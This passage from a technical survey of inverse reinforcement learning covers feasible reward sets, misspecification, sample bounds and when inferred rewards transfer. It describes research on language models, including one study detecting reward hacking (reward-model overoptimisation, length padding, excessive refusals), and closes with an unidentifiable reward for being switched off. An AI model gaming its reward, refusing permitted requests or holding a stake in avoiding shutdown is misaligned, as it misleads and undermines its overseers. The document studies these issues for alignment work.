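Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add observations of imperfect agents to those of an optimal one. Their example is a racing team that can study its professionals, test drivers and trainees. Suppose a second warehouse robot has the same λ as the first, falls at most half a parcel a day short of optimal, and takes the narrow aisle on Monday. Then 10 − λ ≥ 9 − 0.5, so λ is at most 1.5. If the first robot is exactly optimal, the two robots' behavior together puts λ between 1 and 1.5. The first robot would therefore break a vase to deliver 2 more parcels, which we couldn't tell from its behavior alone.

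In the notation of the last section, observing an imperfect agent can limit the penalties ζ, which are otherwise unbounded. If a second agent stays in A forever, it loses ζ(A) at every step, or 10ζ(A) in total with a discount factor of 0.9. If its total loss is at most 1, ζ(A) is at most 0.1. Its behavior doesn't limit ζ(B), since it never leaves B. An imperfect agent is informative only if it does something the optimal one doesn't and the limit on its losses is tight enough to matter.

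Kim and colleagues do not assume an optimal agent. Instead, each demonstrator *k* has a declared maximum loss ε*ₖ*. A reward stays in the set if no demonstrator's loss under that reward exceeds its maximum. The test is the linear program of the last section, except that each demonstrator may fall short of the upper limit *v* by up to ε*ₖ*. If both warehouse robots may lose up to half a parcel, λ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, a range a third as wide as the one from a single perfect robot.

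The set can only shrink as demonstrators join. A new one shrinks it exactly when some reward still in the set would make its loss greater than its declared level. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Let *n* be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let *m* be the share of its time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. The set shrinks if

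ε′ < *m* / *n*

where ε′ is its declared level. The reason is that a reward of 1/*n* on every visited pair and 0 elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, while the new one loses *m*/*n*. With 50 visited pairs and *m* = 0.2, the level must be below 0.004. This is less strict than it looks, because all the rewards together sum to 1.

The measure of success is the gap, the most that the truly optimal policy could fall short of the best policy for any reward left in the set. A gap of zero means that the truly optimal policy is also optimal under every remaining reward. Both guarantees assume that the declared levels don't exclude any of the rewards to be recovered.

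The first guarantee covers demonstrators who are collectively close to optimal. For any weighted mixture of them, the gap is no larger than the mixture's declared level plus the distance between its occupancy and the optimal occupancy.

The second doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. Let *d*\* be the optimal occupancy and *dₖ* that of demonstrator *k*. Call a reward *r* bad if *d*\* loses more than δ under it. The gap is at most δ if, for every bad reward, there is a demonstrator *k* and a reward *r*′ that makes *d*\* optimal, such that moving from *r*′ to *r* favors *d*\* over *dₖ*, and the loss of *dₖ* under *r*′ is within δ of its declared level. The proof adds up three terms:

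loss of *dₖ* under *r* = (loss of *d*\* under *r*) + (*r* − *r*′)·(*d*\* − *dₖ*) + (loss of *dₖ* under *r*′)

The first term is more than δ, the second is positive and the third is at least ε*ₖ* − δ. The demonstrator's loss would therefore exceed ε*ₖ*, which excludes *r*. A finite number of demonstrators is enough. But the declared levels have to be nearly exact here as well as correct. Declaring large losses to be safe keeps the true reward in the set but loses the guarantee.

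Kim and colleagues compare their method with a maximum-entropy method that fits one reward to everybody's behavior. They prove that the maximum-entropy method can fail badly even when the guarantee for their own method is nearly perfect. With one almost optimal demonstrator and enough bad ones, the maximum-entropy method learns that the bad action is better, because it treats frequency as a sign of value. The bad demonstrators don't affect the feasible set, because their declared level of suboptimality is so high that it excludes no rewards.

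The experiment compared both methods on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, using demonstrators who knew the right action at only some portals. The table gives the average loss, over 20 random maps, of the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward.

| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator *k* knows *k* portals: feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
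| Demonstrator *k* knows *k* portals: maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal: feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal: maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row is the impressive result, because no demonstrator in that test knew more than one portal. But these numbers are for a single reward, the one in the set that most favors the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. The guarantees cover the worst-case reward in the set, which the test didn't measure. Every demonstrator also had the same declared level, 0.1, regardless of how many portals it knew.

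A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that take one to five calls to tools such as add and divide. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the rest. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a perfect answer higher than an answer with at most one error. The rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing.

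Someone has to supply the declared levels. If nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous levels and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. This may well produce a useful reward, but if a level is too low, it excludes the true reward and neither guarantee applies.

### Wrong rules and empty sets

Suppose λ is really 3. The second robot, which took the narrow aisle on Monday, then lost 2 parcels rather than the half parcel the observer allowed. The observer still reports the range 1 to 1.5, or 0.5 to 1.5 if both robots are imperfect. Both ranges are narrow and neither contains 3, but the observer cannot detect the error from the data.

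More data might leave the set empty. If the first robot is exactly optimal and one day gives up 2 extra parcels to avoid breaking a vase, λ must be at least 2. The second robot's declared level of rationality implies that λ is at most 1.5, so no value fits both robots. An empty set proves that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The second robot may be less rational than declared, or the two robots may have different goals.

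Relaxing the assumptions until some value fits can give a misleadingly precise estimate. When the robot mixed its choices on both days, no λ fitted until ε reached 1.5, and at that point only λ = 2.5 did. The set contains a single value because the assumptions are only just loose enough to fit the behavior. If the robot is in fact Boltzmann-rational with λ = 3, the interval doesn't include the true value until ε reaches 2.

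Some sets can never be empty. The set that Kim and colleagues use always contains the reward that is equal everywhere, because nobody loses anything under it, so false levels can't empty the set. They also consider adding facts such as "demonstrator 1 beats demonstrator 2 by at least this much", which exclude the equal reward and make the other assumptions refutable. Similarly, any policy that takes every action at least occasionally is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward. An observer who places no limits on the reward therefore can't discover from the agent's behavior in one environment that the Boltzmann rule is wrong.

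How much harm does a wrong rule do when the data raise no alarm? Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for three of the rules:

- Exact optimization tolerates no error at all. If the agent's behavior differs from optimal behavior, the inferred reward makes the wrong actions optimal.
- The Boltzmann rule gives the right optimal policies as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. It gives the right ranking of all policies only if the sole error is in β.
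- The maximum causal entropy rule gives the right ranking only if the sole error is in α. Overall, they place it between the other two.

The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, but only those that follow the pattern it assumes. Suppose the robot that chose the wide aisle on 88% of Mondays and the narrow one on 73% of Tuesdays really has λ = 1.5 and makes mistakes in some other pattern. An observer using the Boltzmann rule infers λ = 3. This estimate correctly identifies the better aisle on each day, but it implies that the robot values a vase at more than 2 parcels, when it actually values one at less than 2.

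All three rules also depend on the discount factor the observer assumes. The agent in the last section gets 1 for staying in A, 2 for staying in B and 0 for moving. With a discount factor of 0.4, it stays in A. An observer who assumes 0.9 concludes that the reward for staying in A is at least 0.9 times the reward for staying in B, which excludes the true reward.

In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in the discount factor would do little damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They conclude instead that very mild errors in the assumed rule linking reward to behavior can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

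Potential shaping explains why. Shaping leaves optimal behavior unchanged only under the discount factor it uses. Suppose the agent's factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. Shaping with a potential Φ at the agent's factor then adds a term that does not cancel under the observer's factor, equal to −0.01 times the potential of the next state. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh the rest of the reward. Two rewards that produce identical behavior in the agent can therefore be at distance 1 when measured with the observer's factor. The observer gives the same answer for both, so that answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

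Something similar happens near the zero reward. With β = 1, a parcel reward of 0.01 and a vase penalty of 0.03, the robot takes the wide aisle on 50.5% of Mondays. With both signs reversed, it does so on 49.5%, so an error of one percentage point in the observed frequency reverses the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous choice rule has this weakness. They add that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which few agents are likely to have and which an observer could exclude by setting a minimum size.

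These are worst cases, and limits on how large or small a reward can be should make both less severe. Chan and colleagues found in a 2021 study, which Skalse and Abate cite, that wrong rules can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate rules reduce them. An observer who can't decide between several rules can report every goal that fits under at least one of them. For the robot with mixed choices, combining the Boltzmann rule with "takes the best option most often" restores the full range from 1 to 4. If the observer also allows for a robot that may lose up to 4 parcels a day, the range becomes 0 to 5, and the observer can no longer be certain that the robot minds breaking vases.

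## Estimating the set from limited data

So far we have assumed the observer knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent does in it. In practice, observers have to estimate both from limited data, so the set of goals they report is also an estimate.

### How far apart two sets are

An observer who estimated the narrow aisle at 9.6 parcels instead of 10 got a range for λ of 0.6 to 3.6 instead of 1 to 4. Every value in either range is within 0.4 of some value in the other, so the Hausdorff distance between the two ranges is 0.4.

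This measure is the Hausdorff distance. For each member of one set, we find the closest member of the other and note the largest gap. We then repeat this from the other set and keep the larger of the two numbers. Lindner and colleagues compare the two directions to recall and precision. An observer who reports only the midpoint, 2.5, includes no false values but misses λ = 1, which is 1.5 away. Reporting 0 to 10 covers every value that fits, but also includes 10, which is at least 6 away from all of them. Extra goals can make a true claim about every remaining goal look doubtful. Missing goals are the bigger danger for someone who wants to make such claims, because they can make a false one look certain.

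To compare sets of reward functions, we also need a distance between two reward functions. Metelli and colleagues (2023) use the largest difference between the two at any state, action and time step. They keep all rewards between −1 and 1, so no two sets can be more than 2 apart.

### Errors about the environment and about the agent

Feasible rewards have the form *r*(*s*, *a*) = V(*s*) − γE[V(*s′*)] − ζ(*s*, *a*). An error in estimating the environment changes the average E[V(*s′*)], and an error in estimating the agent's behavior changes which actions can have a penalty ζ.

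In the two-state example, suppose that moving from A fails 5% of the time and leaves the agent in A, but the observer doesn't know this. Reward 1 had V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10. With the same V, the correct reward for moving from A is 0.045, but the observer calculates 0. Reward 3 had V(A) = 20 and V(B) = 0, so the correct reward for moving is 19.1, but the observer calculates 20. The error is 0.9 for reward 3, twenty times the error for reward 1. Since the set contains rewards with very different values of V, a guarantee for the whole set has to cover the reward with the largest error.

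Metelli and colleagues prove such a guarantee for tasks that last H steps. The distance between the true and estimated sets is at most

2ρ / (1 + ρ)

To find ρ, we add two errors for each state, action and step, multiply the sum by the number of steps left, and take the largest result. The environment error is the total error in the probabilities of the next states. The policy error is 1 if the observer is wrong about whether the agent ever takes that action, and 0 otherwise. With 20 steps left, an environment error of 0.01 alone gives ρ = 0.2 and a bound of 0.33. A policy error of 1 alone gives ρ = 20 and a bound of 1.9, which guarantees almost nothing.

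The guarantee also fails under some common restrictions on the reward. Suppose the agent takes an action that leads to room 1 with probability 51% and to room 2 otherwise, and another action leads to each room with probability 50%. If the reward depends only on the room, the agent must like room 1 at least as much as room 2. An observer who estimates the 51% as 49% concludes that the agent likes room 2 at least as much as room 1. A reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 is then at distance 1 from the estimated set, and this distance doesn't shrink as the true and estimated probabilities approach 50% from opposite sides. If actions can have their own rewards, adding a bonus of 0.02 for the agent's action brings this reward into the estimated set.

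Metelli and colleagues found the same problem when the reward can't change over time, and when the agent's actions must be better than all others by a minimum margin. With a margin, the estimated set can even be empty. Restrictions like these are attractive because they shrink the set, but they also make it more sensitive to small errors.

### How many samples a small environment needs

Suppose the observer has a simulator and can ask where any action leads from any state at any step. Metelli and colleagues prove that, in the hardest problems, every reliable method needs a number of samples on the order of

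(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. The observer wants an estimated set within distance ε of the true one, and accepts a probability δ that the estimate falls outside that distance. If the environment works the same way at every step, H² replaces H³.

The observer must learn about H × S × A combinations of step, state and action. Errors early in the task can affect up to H later steps, which contributes the other H². The S in the bracket comes from having to learn the probability of each possible next state accurately enough for the worst-case V.

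With 20 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the bound, including its constants, is about 394,000 samples, or 39,000 if the environment never changes. Doubling the number of states more than triples the bound, while cutting δ to 0.01% for greater confidence raises it by only a little over a third.

Metelli and colleagues also prove that sampling every combination equally often is enough, and that the number of samples needed grows at the same rate as the lower bound, apart from logarithms. However, their guarantee for this example requires more than 100 billion samples, so we know how the number grows but have only a very wide range for the number itself. Both figures assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy. Poiani and colleagues extended the lower bound to imperfect agents, and it still grows with the number of states.

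Without a simulator, the observer has to reach a state before learning anything about it. Lindner and colleagues designed the algorithm AceIRL for this setting. After each round, it uses the number of visits so far to compute how uncertain the reward still is for every state and action, then explores where that uncertainty matters most. In the worst case, it needs about as many samples as sampling every state and action equally from a simulator. That number grows with H⁵, but we can't compare it directly with the formula above because the paper measures error by how well a policy trained on the recovered reward performs.

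### What a fixed dataset can guarantee

Often the observer has only recordings and can't explore. Lazzati and colleagues proposed their inner and outer sets for this case in 2024. They prove that no method can find tighter sets from these recordings, even with unlimited data. Any larger inner set might include a reward that doesn't fit, and any smaller outer set might leave out one that does.

Because real recordings are finite, putting estimated probabilities straight into the two definitions can break both guarantees. The algorithm PIRLO therefore puts a margin of error around the estimated probabilities. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the reward fits for every environment within the margins, and excludes it from the outer set only if it fits for none. In practice, PIRLO computes slightly more cautious versions of both sets. With high probability, the true feasible set then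 lies between the two sets.

The agent's behavior is exactly optimal under any reward in the inner set, so we could use one to train a stand-in for the agent. If the agent is optimal, anything true of every reward in the outer set is also true of the agent's own reward. We can't tell from the data whether rewards in the outer set but not the inner one fit the behavior. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO to check rewards from other methods, and tried it on highway driving data.

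An observer needs few recordings of the agent itself. If the agent always does the same thing in a given state, seeing it act there once is enough. About 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a state that comes up in 1% of runs, whatever the value of ε. Most of the data must go into learning how the environment works, and with the margins, the amount needed grows with H⁶ instead of H⁴.

If the only recordings are of the agent, the inner set can leave out rewards that explain its behavior. For example, a reward of 0.5 for staying in A, 1 for staying in B and 0 for moving explains an agent that moves from A to B and stays there. But if nobody has seen an agent try to stay in A, that action might also lead to B. Trying to stay would then be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, which is more than the 9 from moving, so this reward isn't in the inner set.

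The same argument excludes any reward function that gives a higher immediate reward to an untried action than to the agent's own, so no reward function in the inner set can describe an agent that gives something up now to get more later. An observer who plans to train a new agent on a reward function from this set might as well copy the old agent's actions. Recordings of someone trying other actions solve this problem.

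### Why exact sets fail with many states

A driver or helicopter pilot faces too many possible states for any dataset to cover. Reinforcement learning methods often handle this by assuming linear structure, meaning that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of *d* known features. The number of samples needed then depends on *d* instead of the number of states.

Lazzati and colleagues show in *Reward Compatibility* that estimating the feasible set can require observing the agent in every situation, even when its reward depends on a single unknown number. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between a wide aisle and a narrow one in each of a million possible floor layouts. Its reward is θ for the wide aisle and 0 for the narrow one, with θ between −1 and 1. If the robot takes the wide aisle in every layout, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the narrow aisle in just one of them,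 the two aisles must be equally good, and only θ = 0 fits. An observer who has seen it take the wide aisle in all but one layout can't tell which set is right, so a reliable method has to look at all million.

The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing the agent's policy. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) gives an algorithm that needs a number of samples independent of the number of states if the observer knows what the agent does in every state.

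Lazzati and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that may lose up to a stated amount, but the example is much weaker in that case. If the robot may lose up to 0.1 on average and the layouts are equally common, the two sets are −0.1 to 1 and −0.1000001 to 1, a difference too small to matter. Loss is proportional to the reward, so a reward that slightly exceeds the limit can always be shrunk slightly to meet it. When the limit is zero, shrinking a reward removes its loss only if the reward shrinks to zero.

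### Scoring rewards instead of listing them

One proposal is to score each reward by how much the agent loses under it compared with the best possible policy. The feasible set consists of the rewards that score exactly zero. For example, somebody chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0. Neither is in the feasible set, but the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, so the first is much more compatible with the choice.

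Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, tests one reward at a time:

1. Explore the environment without any reward in mind, until the data are good enough to plan for whatever reward comes up later.
2. Given a reward, compute the average total that the agent collected in its recordings.
3. Use the exploration data to estimate the most that any policy could collect.
4. Subtract the agent's average from this estimate to get the score, and accept the reward if the score is below a threshold.

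The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate every score to within ε, leaving out constants and logarithms of everything except 1/δ.

| | Recordings of the agent | Exploration runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small environment | (H³SA / ε²) × log(1/δ) | (H³SA / ε²) × (S + log(1/δ)) |
| Linear structure, *d* features | (H³d / ε²) × log(1/δ) | (H⁵d / ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) |

The number of states doesn't appear in the second row. The algorithm avoids the problem of the million layouts because it needs only the agent's average total, which we can estimate from a sample and which barely changes if the agent makes one unexpected choice in a million.

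If the observer has only recordings, even the score may be uncertain, because the best possible total can depend on an action that nobody tried. Lazzati and colleagues compute the best score the recordings allow, which corresponds to the outer set, and the worst, which corresponds to the inner set. They have not yet extended this method to linear structure.

Scores make the problem manageable, but they weaken what we can conclude. Any positive threshold admits rewards under which the agent's behavior is slightly suboptimal. If estimated scores can be off by ε, we can raise the threshold by ε to be sure of keeping every reward that belongs, but this can also admit rewards whose true scores exceed the original threshold by up to 2ε. The extra rewards may differ in every other respect. For example, if the agent chose a muffin over soup, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the soup scores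 only 0.01, even though an agent with that reward would prefer the soup.

The scale of the rewards is a bigger problem. The reward that gives 0 to the muffin and 1 to the cake scores 1, but dividing it by 100 lowers its score to 0.01 without changing any preferences. Every goal therefore passes any positive threshold if its rewards are scaled down enough. The threshold can rule out goals only if the observer also sets a minimum size for rewards, such as by requiring a gap of at least 1 between the best and worst policies. The framework allows this because the observer chooses which rewards to test.

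Lazzati and colleagues call the feasible set a "mere theoretical tool" because no algorithm can output infinitely many rewards. That seems too harsh for small environments, where a linear program can search the whole set. CATY-IRL checks one proposed reward, and finding the most worrying reward that passes is a separate problem.

### Two attempts with language models

A language model has far more possible prompts than a warehouse has layouts. Researchers who infer a language model's rewards choose a family of reward functions in advance, then look for the ones that best explain the model's text.

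In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards. They trained small language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing text each model wrote before and after training. Both versions continued the same prompts, from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, by about 20 tokens (word fragments).

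The family of rewards is narrow. A text's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which are the language model's own internal activations averaged over the text. Only the weights are unknown. Each weight starts with a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, and the trained model's text is assumed to beat the original's with a probability that depends on the difference in reward. The observations came in five rounds, and the distribution from each round became the prior for the next.

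| | Llama-3.2-1B, one round | Llama-3.2-1B, five rounds | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained model's text from a pair | 76.0% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Separates toxic from other text (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.916 |
| Log-determinant (lower means a narrower distribution) | −196 | −897 | −1,285 |

The fall from −196 to −897, which Bou and colleagues read as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity, adds up contributions from every weight. If there are 2,048 weights, matching the width of this model's activations, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell only from about 0.95 to 0.80. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both runs used the same pairs of texts, the difference between them comes from the approximation rather than from evidence.

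The reported calibration is also puzzling. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and each wrong pick has a squared error of at least 0.25. Since 24.8% of picks were wrong, the score should be at least 0.062, but the reported score is 0.053.

The other checks are more convincing. Bou and colleagues retrained the original Llama-3.2-1B using the average of the inferred distribution as its reward. With the reward from the first round of inference, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds led it to write coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real classifier.

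In another test, irrelevant keywords were inserted into some prompts. The spread of the inferred rewards separated the resulting texts from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. The spread is therefore useful for flagging unusual text. Part of this result follows from the method itself, because the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their usual values.

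On a second task, helpfulness, the method picked the right text about 73% of the time with both Llama models.

The ambiguity this method reports is mostly the kind that more data would remove. With the features and the choice rule fixed, unlimited varied data would single out one set of weights. Where the data don't constrain a weight, the distribution repeats the prior. A different set of features might explain the same text with a different reward, and the reported distribution leaves out that uncertainty. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards on frozen features are restrictive and that their results depend on feature quality.

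*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a single reward in order to find reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how its trainers measure quality. The paper assumes that training multiplied the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The reward is then a scale β times the natural logarithm of that factor, plus a constant for each prompt. If training made one answer four times as likely and another answer to the same prompt half as likely, their rewards differ by β ln 8, or about 2.1β.

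To estimate the reward, Beigi and colleagues train a neural network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group in which the rest come from the original model. They then divide the reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. They flag a feature if its contribution to the reward on known examples of reward hacking is more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution.

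The experiments covered three kinds of reward hacking: pushing too hard on an imperfect reward model, padding answers because the reward model favors length, and refusing too many requests. The reconstructed reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real one. Models trained on the reconstructed reward won 48% to 52% of comparisons with the models it was reconstructed from. The flagged features identified hacked answers with over 90% precision, and retraining the models to avoid them reduced hacking while keeping capabilities within 3% of the original.

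Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can produce the same model, but argue that they need only one that explains the change in behavior. That is reasonable for repairing a model. Their family of rewards is also much wider than a weighted sum of frozen features, since a whole network computes the reward. But their rule for choosing one reward is restrictive and leaves almost no ambiguity to report. If training ended early, or changed the model in ways unrelated to the reward, the method would still return a reward that accounts for the change. It also depends on examples of hacking that somebody has already found.

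Both methods learn only from differences between the original model and the trained one. If the original model already flattered its users and training did not change that, the inferred reward would neither favor nor penalize flattery.

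## Which conclusions hold for every reward in the set

An observer who can't narrow the identified set to one reward can still draw robust conclusions, which are true for every reward in the set. For example, we saw that for any λ between 1 and 4, the warehouse robot will break a vase to deliver 5 more parcels. How many robust conclusions an observer can draw depends mostly on whether the agent stays in the environment where the observer watched it.

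### Groups and tolerance

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function *f* that turns a reward function into data, such as a policy or a ranking. Two rewards belong to the same group if they give the same data, so even unlimited data only reveal the group. A use of the reward is another function, *g*, which gives whatever we want to know. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for every pair of rewards,

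*f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂) implies *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂)

Economists apply the same test when they ask whether the data identify a prediction.

Suppose *f* gives the robot's choices on Monday and Tuesday. Leaving out ties, λ falls into one of three groups: below 1, between 1 and 4, or above 4. Whether the robot would break a vase for 4 parcels has the same answer throughout each group, so this question tolerates the ambiguity. The question about 5 parcels does not, because a robot with λ = 4.5 would break the vase and one with λ = 6 wouldn't, though both take the detour on Tuesday. The answer for 5 parcels is still certain for the robot we watched, because its λ is below 4.

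Tolerance is therefore stricter than robustness. It requires the answer to be determined whatever data are observed, while a robust conclusion only has to hold for every reward that fits the data actually observed. A data source can be too ambiguous for some use in general and still provide enough information to determine the answer in a particular case.

### What each kind of data leaves open

For each kind of data, the table lists the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. In every row, these include any change to the reward for an event that can't happen.

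| Data | Changes that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any new value for each state, and any new positive penalties for the actions the agent avoids |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behavior | None |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
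| Noiseless comparisons of any two stretches | Rescaling, and in some environments any change that preserves the order and signs of the rewards |

The optimal-policy row uses the familiar formula with values V and penalties ζ, but the penalties must be above zero because Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Any action it never takes must therefore be worse. This excludes the zero reward unless the agent sometimes takes every action. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be demanding, but a reward learned under it never makes a bad action look optimal.

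In a comparison, a judge watches two recordings and picks the better one. A noisy judge who follows the Boltzmann rule errs more often when the two are close in value. Suppose the judge can also compare a single step with an empty recording, and with β = 1 prefers the step 88% of the time. Then the step's reward is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. Repeating this for every step determines all the rewards, including their scale. It is hard to imagine a person judging an empty recording, though, and if the judge sees only complete runs, the comparisons again can't rule out some potential shaping.

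A noiseless judge usually reveals only the order of the options, but occasionally a tie reveals more. Suppose one action has a reward of 1, another has a reward of 1.9, and the discount factor is 0.9. Taking the first action twice then has the same value as taking the second once (1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9), so a judge who calls them equal reveals the ratio between the two rewards.

Larian and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback from a teacher who makes no mistakes: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region of possible reward weights, because a comparison can rank any two runs, while a demonstration ranks a run only against others from the same starting point. With five queries, demonstrations did best, because each one implies that the teacher prefers it to every alternative from that starting point, while a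 comparison implies a preference over only one alternative.

### Why the ambiguity is harmless in the same environment

For every row of the table except the last, we can use any reward in the group to compute an optimal policy for the environment where we collected the data. Shaping cancels along every path. Moving reward between an action's outcomes doesn't change the action's average reward. New penalties change how much worse the avoided actions are than the others, but they are still worse.

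If the agent was optimal, recovering an optimal policy adds little, since we could have copied the agent. It is more useful when the agent or the judge makes mistakes, because we can then compute a better policy than the one we observed. But we have to find the best policy. A learning algorithm that stops at a suboptimal policy needs a reward that also ranks suboptimal policies correctly, and optimal behavior usually doesn't reveal that ranking.

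Noiseless comparisons are the exception because they give only a ranking, which isn't enough to choose between uncertain outcomes. Suppose the wide aisle always delivers 9 parcels safely, while the narrow aisle delivers 10 but breaks a vase on half of the days. A judge who never errs ranks 10 parcels with no broken vase first, 9 parcels with no broken vase second, and 10 parcels with a broken vase last. Every λ above 1 gives this ranking. The wide aisle is worth 9, and the narrow aisle is worth 10 − λ/2 on average, which is 9.25 if λ = 1.5 and 8.5 if λ = 3. The ranking therefore doesn't determine which aisle is better.

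A judge with β = 1, who sometimes errs, would reveal λ by how often they prefer the 9 safe parcels to the 10 with a broken vase, which is 62% of the time if λ = 1.5 and 88% if λ = 3. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. A judge who never errs can also show which aisle is better by comparing the aisles as gambles instead of comparing single days.

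### Swapping the controls

None of these conclusions carry over to a changed environment. The two-state agent has two buttons in each state. Button 1 keeps it where it is, and button 2 moves it to the other state. We saw it move from A to B and stay there. Now an engineer swaps the buttons only in A, so that button 1 moves the agent to B and button 2 keeps it in A.

The table shows three rewards that fit the original behavior. Rewards 1 and 2 are repeated from earlier, and the last column shows reward 1 after potential shaping has set the value of both states to zero.

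| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 1 after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 in A | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Button 2 in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Button 1 in B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Button 2 in B | 0 | −1 | −1.9 |
| From A, before the swap | Goes to B | Goes to B | Goes to B |
| From A, after the swap | Goes to B | Stays in A | Stays in A |

An agent with reward 1 wants to be in B and presses whichever button takes it there. An agent with reward 2 only wants to avoid certain buttons, and button 2 in A is still not one of them.

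The last column is more worrying because Reward 1 and its shaped version produce the same behavior before the swap, even in a Boltzmann-rational agent. An observer who knew exactly how often the agent errs still couldn't predict where it would go after the swap. Shaping subtracted 0.9 from the reward for button 1 in A because that button led back to A. After the swap, the button leads to B, so the correct amount to subtract would be zero, and the changes no longer cancel.

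If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state, the original behavior implies that the agent likes B at least as much as A. Unless the two are tied, the agent then goes to B under either wiring for every reward left in the set.

### The transfer theorem

Far fewer conclusions may hold for every reward in the set if the reward can depend on what happens after an action. In the narrow aisle, the robot breaks a vase on half of its trips. We can infer from its noisy choices between aisles that a trip through this one is worth 8.5 on average. That average fits a reward of 10 if the vase survives and 7 if it breaks, but also a reward of 7 if it survives and 10 if it breaks. If the staff move some vases so that only one trip in ten breaks one, a trip is worth 9.7 on average under the first reward and 7.3 under the second.

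Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Suppose a new environment has different transition probabilities from the training environment for some states and actions. For any reward R₁ and any numbers chosen for those states and actions, there is a reward R₂ that has the same average rewards as R₁ in training and has the chosen numbers as its average rewards in the new environment. Every policy is therefore worth the same under both rewards in training, so no amount of optimal or noisy behavior there can distinguish them.

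The proof solves two equations for each state and action. Suppose the chance of breaking a vase only falls from 50% to 49%, and we want the aisle to be worth 0 afterwards. If *x* is the reward for an intact vase and *y* the reward for a broken one, we need

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 8.5 and 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* = 0

The solution is *x* = −416.5 and *y* = 433.5. Two different probability distributions always give two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

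Those rewards are unrealistically large, and the theorem depends on allowing them. If a trip must be worth between 0 and 20, the aisle's new average can only be between 8.33 and 8.67. Limiting the size of rewards therefore makes small changes in the environment fairly harmless. The limit helps less when the new environment allows an event that never happened before, because the reward for that event can be anything within the limit.

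The theorem doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the state and the action, since there are then no separate outcomes to move reward between. This restriction is a claim about what the agent cares about, though researchers often treat it as a formality because any reward that depends on the next state can be replaced by its average. Skalse and Abate point out that the replacement is valid only for one set of transition probabilities. Averaging would turn a robot's dislike of broken vases into a fixed preference of 8.5 for the narrow aisle, wherever the staff put the vases. The restriction also isn't enough to guarantee transfer, since the three rewards in the swapped-controls table depend only on the state and the button.

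Noisy comparisons of short recordings avoid the vase problem, because the judge sees intact and broken vases separately. They don't help with the swapped controls, because nobody recorded the agent pressing button 1 in A and arriving in B.

### A weight that no choice touches

So far, each unknown has affected at least some of the choices we saw. Suppose the robot's reward also includes −σ each time somebody switches it off, in addition to the loss from parcels it then fails to deliver. Nothing it did on Monday or Tuesday affected its chance of being switched off, so σ cancels out of both comparisons and can be any number, positive or negative.

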